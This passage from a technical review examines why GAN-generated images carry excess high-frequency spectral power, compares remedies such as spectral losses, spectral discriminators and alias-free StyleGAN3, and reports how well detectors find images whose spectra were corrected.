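$K$ is the number of frequencies in the reduced spectrum. Because of the logarithm, only the ratio of the two powers matters. If the generated image has twice the correct power at some frequency, that frequency adds $(\log 2)^2\approx0.48$ to the sum, whether it contains most of the image's power or almost none of it.

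With this term, the generators that used zero insertion or reshaping lost their peak at the highest frequencies. Their filters could compensate for the upsampling once the loss rewarded it. The bilinear generator improved less, so its lack of fine detail was harder to correct than the high-frequency excess left by zero insertion.

Schwarz and colleagues measured pixel accuracy by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is $-10\log_{10}$ of the mean squared error for pixel values between 0 and 1. A PSNR of 20 decibels corresponds to a typical error of 10% of the brightness range, and 40 decibels to 1%.

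| Upsampling | Artificial images, pixel loss | Artificial images, both losses | Faces, pixel loss | Faces, both losses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bilinear | 21.1 | 20.9 | 34.9 | 37.0 |
| Nearest-neighbour | 30.7 | 30.7 | 40.9 | 39.8 |
| Zero insertion | 38.6 | 38.0 | 42.4 | 43.6 |
| Reshaping | 38.6 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 40.9 |

On the artificial images, the bilinear generator's typical error was about 9% of the brightness range, compared with about 1% for zero insertion. The difference was much smaller on faces, which contain little high-frequency power. The spectral loss changed the scores by only a few decibels in either direction, because the frequencies it corrected were too faint to affect the squared error much.

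Schwarz and colleagues concluded that upsampling alone cannot explain the artifacts and that the discriminator's signal might be at fault. This fits the arithmetic for Chandrasegaran's generators, for which suitable weights also existed. But the generator that Schwarz and colleagues tested only had to memorize ten small images, and the loss supplied the correct spectrum of each one. A GAN's generator has no such target and must produce thousands of different images with the same filters. The findings held when Schwarz and colleagues varied the number of images, but that does not show that a generator could reproduce the correct spectra for a full collection of 1,024-pixel faces.

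The test also doesn't explain why StyleGAN2's images have too much power at high frequencies, when its bilinear upsampling should leave too little. Schwarz and colleagues noted this themselves. Some other part of the network or its training must add the excess.

### Optimizing pixels against a discriminator

To test the discriminator, Schwarz and colleagues replaced the generator with ten grids of adjustable pixel values. They again used ten real images, each with its own label, and assigned one grid to each label. The discriminator received an image with its label and learned to tell the real image from the adjustable one. Its gradient changed the adjustable pixels directly, and these changes alternated with updates to the discriminator, as in ordinary GAN training.

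Shared filters don't limit the pixels in this design, so a fine wave is as easy to produce as a coarse one. If the pixels end up wrong, the likely causes are the discriminator and the way the two sides train together. The discriminator was ProGAN's, again with fewer channels. It shrank its grids by strided convolution, by average pooling, or by blurring and then average pooling. For comparison, Schwarz and colleagues trained a fully connected network, in which every unit of the first layer receives every pixel, so nothing is downsampled.

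On the artificial images, the low-frequency and high-frequency peaks appeared in the adjustable pixels at about the same speed with all three kinds of downsampling, but the faint frequencies between the peaks remained wrong. On faces, the high frequencies, which are also the faint ones, remained wrong. Schwarz and colleagues confirmed the pattern with a photograph from which they had removed most of the low-frequency content. The high frequencies then dominated the image, and the discriminator corrected them well but did poorly on the weakened low frequencies.

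These results contradict the idea that downsampling makes a discriminator blind to high frequencies as such. They also fit Yamaguchi and Kanai's finding that discriminators react strongly to strong high-frequency waves, and Chen and colleagues' finding that they react weakly to changes in faint bands.

Part of the pattern may come from how Schwarz and colleagues measured the error, which was relative to the correct power at each frequency. Suppose an imperfect reconstruction adds noise with a power of 1 at every frequency. The error is 0.01% where the correct power is 10,000 and 100% where it is 1, so an error spread evenly over the spectrum looks like a failure at faint frequencies. This result could therefore occur even if the discriminator treated faint and strong frequencies alike. The failure still matters, because a detector that uses the logarithm of the spectrum also measures relative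 errors.

The pixels themselves showed a second problem:

| Discriminator | PSNR, artificial images | PSNR, faces |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average pooling | 16.3 | 25.4 |
| Blurring, then average pooling | 23.3 | 24.2 |
| Strided convolution | 23.3 | 25.5 |
| Fully connected, no downsampling | 26.2 | 28.1 |

On faces, the squared error was about 1.8 to 2.5 times as large with downsampling as without it. The reconstructions from the downsampling discriminators had visible artifacts, while those from the fully connected network looked reasonably good. Blurring before pooling, the standard remedy for aliasing, gave the lowest score on faces, so aliasing is probably not the only problem with the signal.

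The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of downsampling. A fully connected network also has separate weights for every pixel, which may help it reproduce ten particular images, whereas a convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere. Even the fully connected network's score of 28.1 was well below the 34.9 to 42.4 of the generators trained on correct pixels. Some of that gap is expected, because a discriminator only learns which images are real and never receives the pixel-by-pixel difference between a generated image and the real one.

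Failure to converge is a less likely explanation here than in a full GAN, because Schwarz and colleagues checked that the discriminator's scores approached zero by the end of training. A score of zero corresponds to a probability of one half that an image is real. The discriminator had thus largely stopped distinguishing the adjustable images from the real ones while they still differed, which is close to a literal blind spot.

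The R1 penalty might still explain the discriminator's insensitivity. Schwarz and colleagues used a penalty strength of 10, and the penalty alone can make a simple discriminator miss faint differences. Repeating the test with a weaker penalty would show how much of the insensitivity comes from the network and how much from the penalty.

In another variant, Schwarz and colleagues made the discriminator's signal much better by adding a second discriminator, a fully connected network that received the full two-dimensional Fourier transform of the image. The PSNR on faces rose to between 46.3 and 53.9 dB, depending on the kind of downsampling in the ordinary discriminator. At 53 dB, the typical error is about 0.2% of the brightness range. With a convolutional network receiving the same Fourier transform, the PSNR was only 24.9 to 27.5 dB.

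Training against a discriminator can therefore recover even faint detail almost exactly, if the discriminator has a suitable architecture. The fully connected discriminator that worked is impractical for large images, because for a 1,024 × 1,024 image, each unit in its first layer would need more than a million weights per color channel.

These experiments used ten images at 64 pixels. Under the $1/f^2$ rule, the finest wave along an axis has 256 times as much power at this size as in an image 1,024 pixels wide, so the experiments did not cover frequencies as faint as those that reveal that large faces are generated. The discriminator also had only one correct image per label to learn, whereas in a real GAN it has to learn which spectra are typical of thousands of different photographs.

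Two studies of complete models are consistent with a discriminator that can respond to fine detail. When Li and colleagues removed the high frequencies from their SNGAN's images, the trained discriminator's average score rose at every cutoff they tried. The generator could apparently have scored higher by producing smoother images, but it had not learned to. This suggests that the problem lies in the generator, although the test changed whole frequency bands at once, and the gradients that train the generator reflect only very small changes.

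*Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026) reports on diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many steps and normally train without a discriminator. Further training against a discriminator raised the share of power in the high-frequency band to 0.198% in a model called DeCo, compared with 0.019% under the best sampling settings without that training. A discriminator can therefore make a modern generator change a band that holds a small fraction of a percent of an image's power. Another model, PixArt, hardly changed. More high-frequency power also doesn't guarantee a correct spectrum. Sharpening DeCo's original images until their spectra matched produced only a small part of the improvement in FID.

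### Fresh discriminators against frozen generators

An older experiment tested whether a discriminator could find any difference between a trained generator's images and real ones. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) trained a DCGAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through its training images, then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator's error quickly fell towards zero, and its accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 training steps. This happened even after 25 passes, when the generated images already looked very good.

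The result makes it unlikely that a GAN's discriminator has no way to tell generated images from real ones, which is one version of the blind-spot account. A new network learned to do so almost immediately once the generator stopped changing. Fifty steps leave little time to memorize individual photographs, so the network probably found a feature that most of the generated images shared.

The experiment does not show which feature the discriminator used. Arjovsky and Bottou did not measure spectra or restrict the discriminator to a frequency band. DCGAN's transposed convolutions tend to leave a checkerboard pattern, which would have been easy to detect, but the discriminator could equally have used colors, textures or badly formed shapes.

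Their own explanation was that real and generated images lie on thin surfaces with almost no overlap. For instance, if a generator turns 100 random numbers into an image, its images lie on surfaces of at most 100 dimensions, in a space with one dimension for every pixel value. Under fairly mild conditions, a perfect discriminator exists however close the real and generated surfaces are. By this argument, a classifier could separate the images even if their average spectra were identical.

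The experiment also showed that a very accurate discriminator can still give the generator a poor training signal. The perfect discriminator is constant around almost every real and generated image, so its gradient there is zero. Arjovsky and Bottou measured the gradient that their new discriminator would have passed to the frozen generator. With the original loss, the gradient shrank as the discriminator improved, in the best case by five orders of magnitude within 4,000 steps. With the non-saturating loss, it grew large and noisy, and generator updates based on it made the images noticeably worse.

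This weakens the argument, which the success of simple detectors seems to support, that a GAN would lose its artifacts if its discriminator were as good as the detector. A detector only has to classify images correctly, but a discriminator must also provide a gradient that moves generated images toward real ones. A sharper boundary between the two can make that gradient less useful to the generator.

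Later studies repeated the design with much better generators. In *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024), Zebin You, Xinyu Zhang and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier to distinguish ImageNet photographs from images generated by StyleGAN-XL, a large GAN with an FID of 2.30. The classifiers' accuracy on held-out images ranged from 96.85% to 99.95%. The researchers suggested, but did not test, that the GAN's discriminator had not removed these differences because it trains against a changing generator, while a classifier trains against a fixed one.

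One study tested separate frequency bands, but on images from a diffusion model. A classifier had trouble when given only the very lowest frequencies but was highly accurate on every other band tested. If GAN images behave the same way, high frequencies are one of several sufficient clues, and a fresh discriminator's success would be weak evidence of which one it used.

*Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"* (Pathak and Dufour, 2023) used the frozen-generator design to test whether a generator could avoid what a classifier detects. Pathak and Dufour trained classifiers on faces from 15 StyleGAN2 networks and tested them on faces from others that had started from different random weights. A ResNet-50 was 99.3% accurate on the new faces, so separately trained generators make many of the same mistakes. The paper calls these shared mistakes "knowledge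 gaps" left by the discriminators.

They then trained new StyleGAN2 networks against both the usual discriminator and one of the frozen classifiers, which had a weight of 0.001 in the loss. Other ResNet-50 classifiers from the first round, which the new generators had never trained against, recognized 2.8% of the new images. The average FID was 36.62, compared with 36.98 before. StyleGAN2 could therefore evade these classifiers without worsening its FID once its training signal included one of them, which suggests that the original training signal had been the obstacle.

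ResNet-50 classifiers trained on the new generators' images recognized 99.6% of faces from other generators of the same round, so the new images still had flaws. The same classifiers recognized none of the images from the original generators. Evidently one set of shared artifacts had replaced another, though the new generators may instead have kept the old artifacts and added a pattern that misled the old classifiers. Pathak and Dufour did not compare the spectra, so it is unknown whether either set of artifacts lay in the high frequencies.

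## Spectral losses, spectral discriminators and alias-free generators

If the generator introduces the spectral artifacts, it may need better filters. If the discriminator gives too weak a signal to correct them, it may help to add a loss or a second network that measures the spectrum directly. Researchers tried all three remedies from 2020 onwards, while one group instead hid the highest frequencies from the discriminator.

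### A penalty on the generator's spectrum

The most direct remedy is spectral regularization, which Durall and colleagues proposed together with their detector. It adds a term to the generator's loss:

$$L=L_{\text{generator}}+\lambda L_{\text{spectral}}$$

The training program computes the reduced spectrum of each generated image and divides it by its value at zero frequency, which brings all the values into the range from 0 to 1. It then compares the result with the average spectrum of 1,000 real images, normalized in the same way. If $p_i$ is the generated image's value at frequency $i$ and $a_i$ is the real average, the spectral term for an image $M$ pixels wide is the binary cross-entropy

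$$L_{\text{spectral}}=-\frac{1}{M/2-1}\sum_i\left[a_i\log p_i+(1-a_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]$$

The derivative of each summand, including its minus sign, is $(p_i-a_i)/(p_i(1-p_i))$. It is zero only at $p_i=a_i$, so the loss is lowest when every generated image has exactly the average spectrum.

This formula still gives faint frequencies little weight. Suppose the correct value is 0.1 at one frequency and 0.0001 at another, and the generated image is 10% too strong at both. The error at the stronger frequency raises the loss about 1,100 times as much as the error at the fainter one. But if the fainter frequency is ten times too strong, its error raises the loss slightly more than the 10% error at the stronger one. The loss is therefore better suited to removing the large surplus that transposed convolutions leave than to making the final adjustments. The logarithmic loss that Schwarz and colleagues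 used on their isolated generators does not have this weakness.

Durall and colleagues also added three convolutional layers with 5×5 filters after the generator's last upsampling step, because their autoencoder tests had shown that small filters could not correct the spectrum. With these layers and the spectral loss, the average spectra of four GANs trained on CelebA faces came much closer to the real one. Training also seemed more stable. The FID of an ordinary DCGAN with transposed convolutions fell but fluctuated strongly during training, and the high values coincided with mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a narrow range of images. With the spectral loss, the FID fell and stayed low. An LSGAN behaved the same way.

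*Spectral Distribution Aware Image Generation* (Jung and Keuper, 2020) separated the effect of larger filters and extra layers from that of the spectral loss on 64-pixel faces. Without any spectral loss, the larger filters and extra layers improved DCGAN's FID from 17.75 to 15.26 and LSGAN's from 18.42 to 15.52, so the extra layers may account for some of the benefit that the original experiments credited to the loss. However, a classifier that used only the reduced spectrum recognized the new images more easily. The larger filters made the generator better able to correct its spectrum, but the ordinary discriminator did not train it to do so.

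When they added the regularization to the enlarged DCGAN, its FID worsened from 15.26 to 29.88, and two of five training runs collapsed before the 200th pass through the data. In tests by Chen and colleagues, however, the regularization improved the FID of a different network, SNGAN, on all three datasets, most of all on bedrooms. Whether the regularization stabilizes training therefore seems to depend on the GAN and its settings.

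Jung and Keuper attributed the problems to using an average as the target. The photographs in FFHQ differ greatly in fine detail, and their spectra fall into two fairly distinct groups at the highest frequency. A blurred background and curly hair should not have the same spectrum, but the penalty pushes both towards the same curve.

### Reweighting images by their spectra

SSD-GAN, the modified GAN that Chen and colleagues had tried on a checkerboard, adds a small classifier $C$ to the discriminator. It receives the reduced spectrum $\phi(x)$ of a greyscale version of the image and learns to tell real spectra from generated ones. The combined score is

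$$D_{\text{ss}}(x)=\lambda D(x)+(1-\lambda)\,C(\phi(x))$$

with $\lambda=0.5$ in the main experiments. Chen and colleagues found that gradients through $C$ harmed training, which they attributed to the amount of information that the reduced spectrum discards. They therefore blocked these gradients and treated the classifier's output as a fixed number when updating the other two networks.

The classifier can then change only how much each image counts. With $\lambda=0.5$, the generator's gradient for an image is the gradient of the ordinary score $D$ multiplied by $1/(D+C)$. Suppose two generated images both have $D=0.2$, but one has a poor spectrum with $C=0.1$ and the other a good one with $C=0.8$. The factors are 3.3 and 1, so the image with the poor spectrum gets more than three times the weight of the other. Ordinary training would multiply both gradients by 5. In the discriminator's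 own update, generated images with convincing spectra get more weight instead.

This reweighting gives the generator no information about how to change the spectrum. If the ordinary discriminator's gradient contains nothing about an error, multiplying the gradient by three does not help. The method can work only indirectly, by making the discriminator train more on images whose spectra have few detectable flaws and the generator learn more from images whose spectra are bad.

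On FFHQ at 1,024 pixels, the method improved StyleGAN's FID from 4.40 to 4.06. It also brought the average spectrum of 5,000 generated images clearly closer to that of real photographs, except at the corners, where the highest diagonal frequencies lie. Chen and colleagues suggested that compression had left too little information at these frequencies in the real photographs for a GAN to learn.

They also compared the method with spectral regularization, using SNGAN on two collections of small photographs (CIFAR-100 and STL-10) and on bedrooms. The table gives FIDs:

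| Method | CIFAR-100, 32 pixels | STL-10, 48 pixels | Bedrooms, 128 pixels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SNGAN | 22.61 | 39.56 | 25.87 |
| With spectral regularization | 21.39 | 38.16 | 16.95 |
| With SSD-GAN's classifier | 19.28 | 36.41 | 15.17 |
| With both | 19.25 | 35.41 | 10.61 |

Li and colleagues trained SNGAN with and without the classifier and found that it added only about 3% to the training time on CIFAR-10 and 5% on STL-10. But better FIDs do not show that the spectra are correct. Chen and colleagues pointed out that the network used to compute the FID also loses some high frequencies when it reduces a large image to a short list of features.

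### A second discriminator for the spectrum

Jung and Keuper train the generator with gradients from a spectral discriminator. This discriminator computes the Fourier transform of an image, reduces it to one value per frequency, and turns a weighted sum of these values into a probability. It has only 47 parameters for a 64-pixel image and 726 for a 1,024-pixel one. The spectral discriminator and the ordinary image discriminator train separately with the same kind of loss, and the generator minimizes the average of the losses it receives from them. Jung and Keuper kept the larger filters and the three extra layers in the generator, so it could adjust its spectrum in response.

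They measured the result in several ways. The spectral difference is the sum of the absolute differences between the average real and generated spectra. The cloaking score comes from a logistic regression, a classifier based on a weighted sum, trained on the reduced spectra of single images:

$$\text{cloaking score}=1-2\,|\text{accuracy}-0.5|$$

A score of 1 means that the classifier can only guess, and a score of 0 means that it makes no errors. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a support vector machine retrained on images from each network. All the networks are DCGANs with the extra layers, trained on FFHQ faces:

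| Size and method | FID | Spectral difference | Cloaking score | Retrained detector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 64 pixels, no remedy | 15.26 | 1.293 | 0.16 | 89% |
| 64 pixels, regularization | 29.88 | 0.311 | 0.25 | 79% |
| 64 pixels, spectral discriminator | 15.59 | 0.042 | 0.84 | 59% |
| 128 pixels, no remedy | 19.91 | 1.579 | 0.00 | 99% |
| 128 pixels, regularization | 41.90 | 0.449 | 0.08 | 98% |
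| 128 pixels, spectral discriminator | 19.90 | 0.087 | 0.72 | 66% |
| 256 pixels, no remedy | 20.13 | 9.826 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 256 pixels, regularization | 29.81 | 0.786 | 0.01 | 100% |
| 256 pixels, spectral discriminator | 20.86 | 0.229 | 0.50 | 89% |

The spectral discriminator did better than the regularization on every measure, and all five of its stability runs at 64 pixels succeeded, but it became less effective as image size increased. At 256 pixels, the regularization reduced the spectral difference by more than 90%, yet the retrained detector still made almost no mistakes. Individual images can therefore remain easy to recognize as generated even when the average spectra differ little.

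A discriminator this simple has a limitation of its own. Jung and Keuper wanted the generator to learn the whole distribution of real spectra, but a single weighted sum cannot enforce that. With the logarithmic loss, the discriminator's loss is convex in its weights, and when all the weights are zero, its slope is

$$\tfrac12\left(\bar v_{\text{gen}}-\bar v_{\text{real}}\right)$$

where $\bar v_{\text{gen}}$ and $\bar v_{\text{real}}$ are the average spectra. If the averages agree, the slope is zero, so zero weights are already optimal and the discriminator gives every image a probability of one half. It would then have no objection to a generator whose spectra all lay midway between the two groups of real ones. Unlike regularization, though, it does not push each image towards the average. At 64 pixels the spread of the generated spectra also matched the real spread closely, which the ordinary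 discriminator may have maintained.

The cloaking score also favours this method, because it uses the same kind of classifier that the generator trained against. If training had reached equilibrium, the score would have been close to 1. It fell to 0.50 at 256 pixels, so the generator did not fully correct its spectrum even with a direct signal about it.

In a larger test, Jung and Keuper fine-tuned an already trained StyleGAN2 on 1,024-pixel face images. The spectral difference fell from 32.25 to 5.98, while the FID worsened slightly, from 2.73 to 3.33. The cloaking score rose only from 0.09 to 0.24, which corresponds to a drop in the classifier's accuracy from about 95% to 88%.

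### Different images with the same reduced spectrum

An image can have the correct reduced spectrum and still be wrong. For example, the four-pixel rows 1, 0, 0, 0 and ½, ½, ½, −½ have Fourier transforms 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, −i, 1, i, so both rows have power 1 at every frequency. Their transforms differ only in phase, which determines where the waves reinforce each other and therefore where an edge or an eye appears.

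In two dimensions, averaging over all directions discards still more information. For example, horizontal and vertical stripes of the same width have the same reduced spectrum. A 1,024 × 1,024 greyscale image has more than a million pixel values, but its reduced spectrum has only about 725 values, so a generator can correct the spectrum in many ways that do not make the picture more realistic.

In their test with adjustable pixels, Schwarz and colleagues found that adding Jung and Keuper's discriminator to the ordinary one made the error in the reduced spectrum much smaller, but the pictures looked worse. On faces, PSNR, a measure of pixel accuracy, rose by only 0.1 to 1.6 decibels with the downsampling discriminators. On the artificial images with two spectral peaks, it fell from 23.3 to 15.6 decibels with an ordinary discriminator that blurred before pooling. In the same test, a spectral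 discriminator that received the full Fourier transform, including phase, produced nearly exact faces, which supports the view that the information missing from the reduced spectrum was responsible.

### Filtering aliases inside the generator

In *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021) redesigned the generator for a different reason, to prevent "texture sticking". In videos made by gradually changing StyleGAN2's input, hair and skin texture often stayed at fixed pixel positions while the head moved. They traced this to cues about pixel positions inside the network, which came from the image borders, random noise added at each pixel, and aliasing. Even very faint aliasing was enough to cause sticking, because the trained network amplified it over many layers.

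Their generator, StyleGAN3, treats each feature map as samples of a continuous image. An operation is acceptable if shifting its input by any distance, even a fraction of a pixel, shifts its output by the same distance. Ordinary convolution meets this condition, but upsampling does so only if it removes the copied spectrum. Karras and colleagues therefore replaced bilinear interpolation with a longer filter, which uses six input values along each axis and cuts off high frequencies much more sharply.

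Nonlinear operations need filtering too. Take a cosine wave with three cycles across a row of eight values, where the limit is four cycles, and replace its negative parts with zero. The continuous result is

$$\frac1\pi+\frac12\cos\theta+\frac{2}{3\pi}\cos2\theta-\frac{2}{15\pi}\cos4\theta+\dots$$

The $\cos2\theta$ term has six cycles, which eight values cannot represent, so it appears as a false wave of two cycles. StyleGAN3 avoids this by first doubling the resolution, so that the row has sixteen values and can hold the six-cycle wave. It then applies the nonlinearity, filters out everything above the original limit, and returns to eight values. The $\cos4\theta$ term, with twelve cycles, still aliases at the doubled resolution, but it is only a fifth as strong as the $\cos2\theta$ term. Karras and colleagues found doubling sufficient in practice.

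They also set the cutoff of most layers well below the Nyquist frequency, because no practical filter stops exactly at its cutoff. In one example, this improved the worst-case suppression of aliases from 6 to 40 decibels, reducing them to a hundredth of their original magnitude instead of a half. The last two layers keep the full frequency range because sharp detail requires it. The design therefore filters least in the layers that produce the finest detail, where spectral artifacts are most conspicuous.

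This arrangement addresses an objection by Khayatkhoei and Elgammal, who argued that a generator needs the copied spectrum because its filters would otherwise have no high frequencies to shape. In StyleGAN3, upsampling only raises the maximum frequency the signal can represent, and the nonlinear operations add the new high-frequency content.

Image quality hardly changed. On FFHQ at 1,024 pixels, the FID was 2.70 for a StyleGAN2 with a slightly modified input, 2.79 for StyleGAN3-T, and 3.07 for StyleGAN3-R, which also handles rotation. On a less tightly aligned set of the same faces, both new versions scored slightly better than StyleGAN2. Training StyleGAN3-T took 42% more computing time than training StyleGAN2, and StyleGAN3-R took 103% more, although both have fewer parameters.

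Karras and colleagues compared the average two-dimensional power spectra of 70,000 real and 70,000 generated faces. They also plotted slices along single directions, because averaging over directions could hide a grid. The spectrum of StyleGAN3-T matched that of the photographs closely, and better than the spectra of two other recent generators did. They did not include StyleGAN2 in this comparison or test whether a classifier could tell single images apart by their spectra. But because they left the discriminator's design unchanged, the result suggests that an ordinary discriminator can train a suitable generator to produce a nearly correct average spectrum.

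StyleGAN3-R also needed a change to training. At the start, Karras and colleagues blurred every image the discriminator received, real or generated, using a Gaussian filter with a width parameter of 10 pixels. They reduced the blur to zero over the first 200,000 images. At full strength, the filter removes more than 99% of the amplitude of a wave that repeats every 20 pixels. Without the blur, training sometimes collapsed early. The generator took slightly longer to produce high frequencies, and the discriminator was so sensitive to missing fine detail at this stage that it could reject generated images on that basis alone. StyleGAN3-T did not use the blur.

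### Hiding high frequencies from the discriminator

Li and colleagues applied a similar idea throughout training, trying two ways to stop the discriminator from using high-frequency errors as a shortcut. The high-frequency filter removes every frequency beyond a radius $R$ from both real and generated images before the discriminator receives them. High-frequency confusion leaves real images unchanged and replaces the high frequencies of each generated image with those of a real one.

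The filter has to apply at every point where the discriminator receives an image. On 32-pixel photographs from CIFAR-10, an unmodified SNGAN had an FID of 20.05, compared with 21.29 when the filter was applied everywhere with a radius of 12. When Li and colleagues filtered images only during the discriminator's updates, the FID rose to 350. A plausible reason is that the discriminator had never been trained on real high frequencies, but its response to them was still used to train the generator. Filtering only the generated images also gave an FID of 350, presumably because the discriminator could distinguish them by their missing detail.

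Larger radii worked better, and 20 was the best in most tests on CIFAR-10. In a 32-pixel image, purely horizontal or vertical waves reach only 16 cycles, and the corner of the spectrum is at about 22.6. A radius of 20 therefore hides only the finest diagonal waves, about 2% of all the coefficients. The FID was 18.54 at this radius and 19.59 at a radius of 22, where the filter removes at most one coefficient, the one for the checkerboard pattern. Either this single pattern matters or differences of about half a point are within the normal variation between runs.

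The gains were largest on CelebA faces at 128 pixels, where the filter improved SNGAN's FID from 12.46 to 7.17 and that of SSGAN, a related network, from 8.90 to 6.21. InfoMAX-GAN improved from 21.52 to 6.59, but its baseline was unusually poor. These figures use the best radius for each dataset, so they are somewhat optimistic.

Li and colleagues also plotted the reduced spectra. With either method, the generated images matched real photographs better than before at low frequencies and no worse at high frequencies. The generator gets no gradient at the frequencies the filter hides, so any improvement there must come indirectly, through the generator's own filters that also shape the visible frequencies.

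SSD-GAN makes training more sensitive to the spectrum, while the high-frequency filter makes the discriminator less sensitive to it, yet both improved the FID. On CIFAR-10, SSD-GAN reduced SNGAN's FID to 16.73, and adding the filter reduced it further to 15.40. The filter applied only to the ordinary discriminator, so the spectral classifier still received every frequency. The discriminator could then evaluate mainly the image's content while the classifier evaluated its spectrum.

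### The remedies compared in full training

These methods were reported with different GANs, datasets and measures, but Schwarz and colleagues compared several of them under the same conditions. They tested SSD-GAN's reweighting, the spectral discriminator and the approach of *SWAGAN* (2021), in which both the generator and the discriminator work with wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. Wavelets keep fine and coarse detail in separate channels, but the fine detail remains as faint as before. Schwarz and colleagues did not test the focal frequency loss, a training loss that Liming Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2020. They cite that work among those that locate the bias in the generator's filters.

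They measured spectral errors with a support vector machine that uses the two numbers of Dzanic's detector, the level and slope of the spectrum in its top quarter. The ideal accuracy is 50%. The networks were a reduced ProGAN, trained from scratch, and SNGAN. Each cell gives the classifier's accuracy, followed by the FID:

| Network and images | Original | Wavelets | Reweighting | Spectral discriminator |
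|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ProGAN, faces, 64 pixels | 72% / 31.0 | 73% / 39.8 | 73% / 33.7 | 62% / 31.0 |
| ProGAN, cats, 128 pixels | 88% / 106.1 | 74% / 122.5 | 77% / 119.3 | 62% / 114.6 |
| SNGAN, cats, 128 pixels | 75% / 78.0 | 59% / 59.2 | 65% / 80.6 | 58% / 63.0 |

The spectral discriminator gave the lowest accuracy in every row. Small differences mean little, because the classifier was tested on only 200 images, giving a standard error of about three percentage points. Schwarz and colleagues acknowledged that the reduced ProGAN's images were not completely photorealistic, although they reproduced characteristic features of the photographs.

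In the last row, wavelets and the spectral discriminator have almost the same accuracy, but the plotted spectra showed that the spectral discriminator matched the real images better. Schwarz and colleagues warned that a classifier based on a fitted slope can make a remedy look more successful than it is. For example, a fitted line can have nearly the right level and slope even if the curve is too low in the middle of the range and too high at the end. In their other experiments, the accuracies agreed with the plots.

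The spectral discriminator also reduced the peaks left by zero insertion in the reduced ProGAN, but did not remove them. On small faces, the classifier's accuracy was 66% for zero insertion, 62% for nearest-neighbour copying and 57% for bilinear interpolation. The peak had disappeared in the isolated generator, but that generator received the correct spectrum of every image, which is more information than a discriminator provides.

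They then fine-tuned StyleGAN2 with the spectral discriminator on three collections of larger images:

| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cats, 256 pixels | 92% | 80% | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| AFHQ Dog, 512 pixels | 92% | 66% | 7.4 | 12.1 |
| FFHQ, 1,024 pixels | 99% | 94% | 2.8 | 3.1 |

On the faces, image quality and spectral error both stayed nearly the same. On the dogs, the spectrum improved greatly, but the FID became much worse. The fine-tuned network had mostly altered the backgrounds, which corrected the reduced spectrum without making the dogs more realistic. Karras and colleagues also found that poor downsampling had left aliasing artifacts in the original AFHQ collection, the source of the dog photographs, and they rebuilt it for their own experiments. The spectral discriminator may therefore have partly rewarded the network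 for imitating badly resized photographs.

Schwarz and colleagues concluded that existing architectures have to trade image quality against a correct spectrum. Their experiment supports this for an already trained network that is briefly fine-tuned with a discriminator limited to the reduced spectrum. Training from scratch or giving the discriminator more information might produce a different result.

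Schwarz and colleagues' finding that a peak remained in the face spectra seems to conflict with the much smaller spectral difference that Jung and Keuper reported for the same network. Schwarz and colleagues averaged the power across images and then took the logarithm, whereas Jung and Keuper took the logarithm first. Suppose the power at the highest frequency is 1 in nine images and 1,000 in a tenth. The average power is about 101, whose base-10 logarithm is 2.0, but the average of the ten logarithms is only 0.3. The peak was significant only when the logarithm was taken after averaging, which suggests that images with unusually strong high frequencies contributed much of it.

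### Frequency-aware discriminators since 2025

Some newer discriminators process frequencies within their layers. *EMBER-2* (2025) describes a cosmology GAN that predicts the distribution of ordinary matter from that of dark matter. Fourier features in its discriminator blocks let the network combine spectral and spatial information without adding a separate spectral loss or reducing the spectrum to a single curve. But success with simulated matter would not show that the design corrects the high frequencies of photographs, which are much fainter.

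The closest recent case for photographs is *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion*, which trained diffusion models with a discriminator and found that the effect on high frequencies varied greatly between models. Neither study shows that a discriminator can remove the spectral difference from photographs in general. *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025), a survey, still describes excess high-frequency power as the most representative spectral sign of a generated image, and says that training objectives often neglect frequency information. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) lists several newer detectors that rely on spectral differences, but notes that the patterns they use mostly vary from one generator to another.

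## Whether generated images stay detectable after the spectrum is repaired

If the spectral error was a GAN image's only detectable flaw, a classifier should be unable to tell the corrected image from a photograph. Otherwise, it should still succeed by using other evidence. Testing this requires a classifier trained on corrected images, because one trained on the original images shows only whether the original artifact is still present.

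### Correcting finished GAN images

Dong, Kumar and Liu (2022), in *Think Twice Before Detecting GAN-generated Fake Images from their Spectral Domain Imprints*, altered the spectra of finished images from eight generators, most of them GANs. In some tests they corrected only the reduced spectrum, and in others they also corrected the regular patterns in the two-dimensional spectrum. They then applied detectors trained on unaltered images. One was a support vector machine (SVM) that receives the reduced spectrum, like the classifier of Durall and colleagues. Another was a small convolutional network that receives the whole spectrum, like the one Frank and colleagues built. The table gives their accuracy on five of the GANs:

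| Generator | SVM, unaltered images | SVM, reduced spectrum corrected | Network, unaltered images | Network, reduced spectrum corrected | Network, patterns also corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BigGAN | 78.81% | 50.22% | 94.59% | 93.28% | 68.44% |
| CycleGAN | 90.55% | 51.35% | 99.48% | 94.33% | 53.30% |
| ProGAN | 92.21% | 50.15% | 97.62% | 91.49% | 64.58% |
| StyleGAN | 74.23% | 50.08% | 85.48% | 80.13% | 64.05% |
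| StyleGAN2 | 76.98% | 50.34% | 92.55% | 87.02% | 69.28% |

Correcting the reduced spectrum brought the SVM's accuracy close to 50% for all eight generators. A classifier that labels every image as real scores 50% if half the test images are real. The network lost only about one to six points because the full spectrum still contained patterns that averaging over all directions hides. Its accuracy dropped sharply only when Dong and colleagues corrected those patterns too.

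Dong and colleagues also tested the pixel-based detector of Wang and colleagues, which was trained on ProGAN images. It was less accurate on the corrected images but still detected many of them. They inferred that the detector relies partly on spectral evidence, even though it receives pixels. Its remaining success suggests that it also uses other evidence, or that the correction was incomplete.

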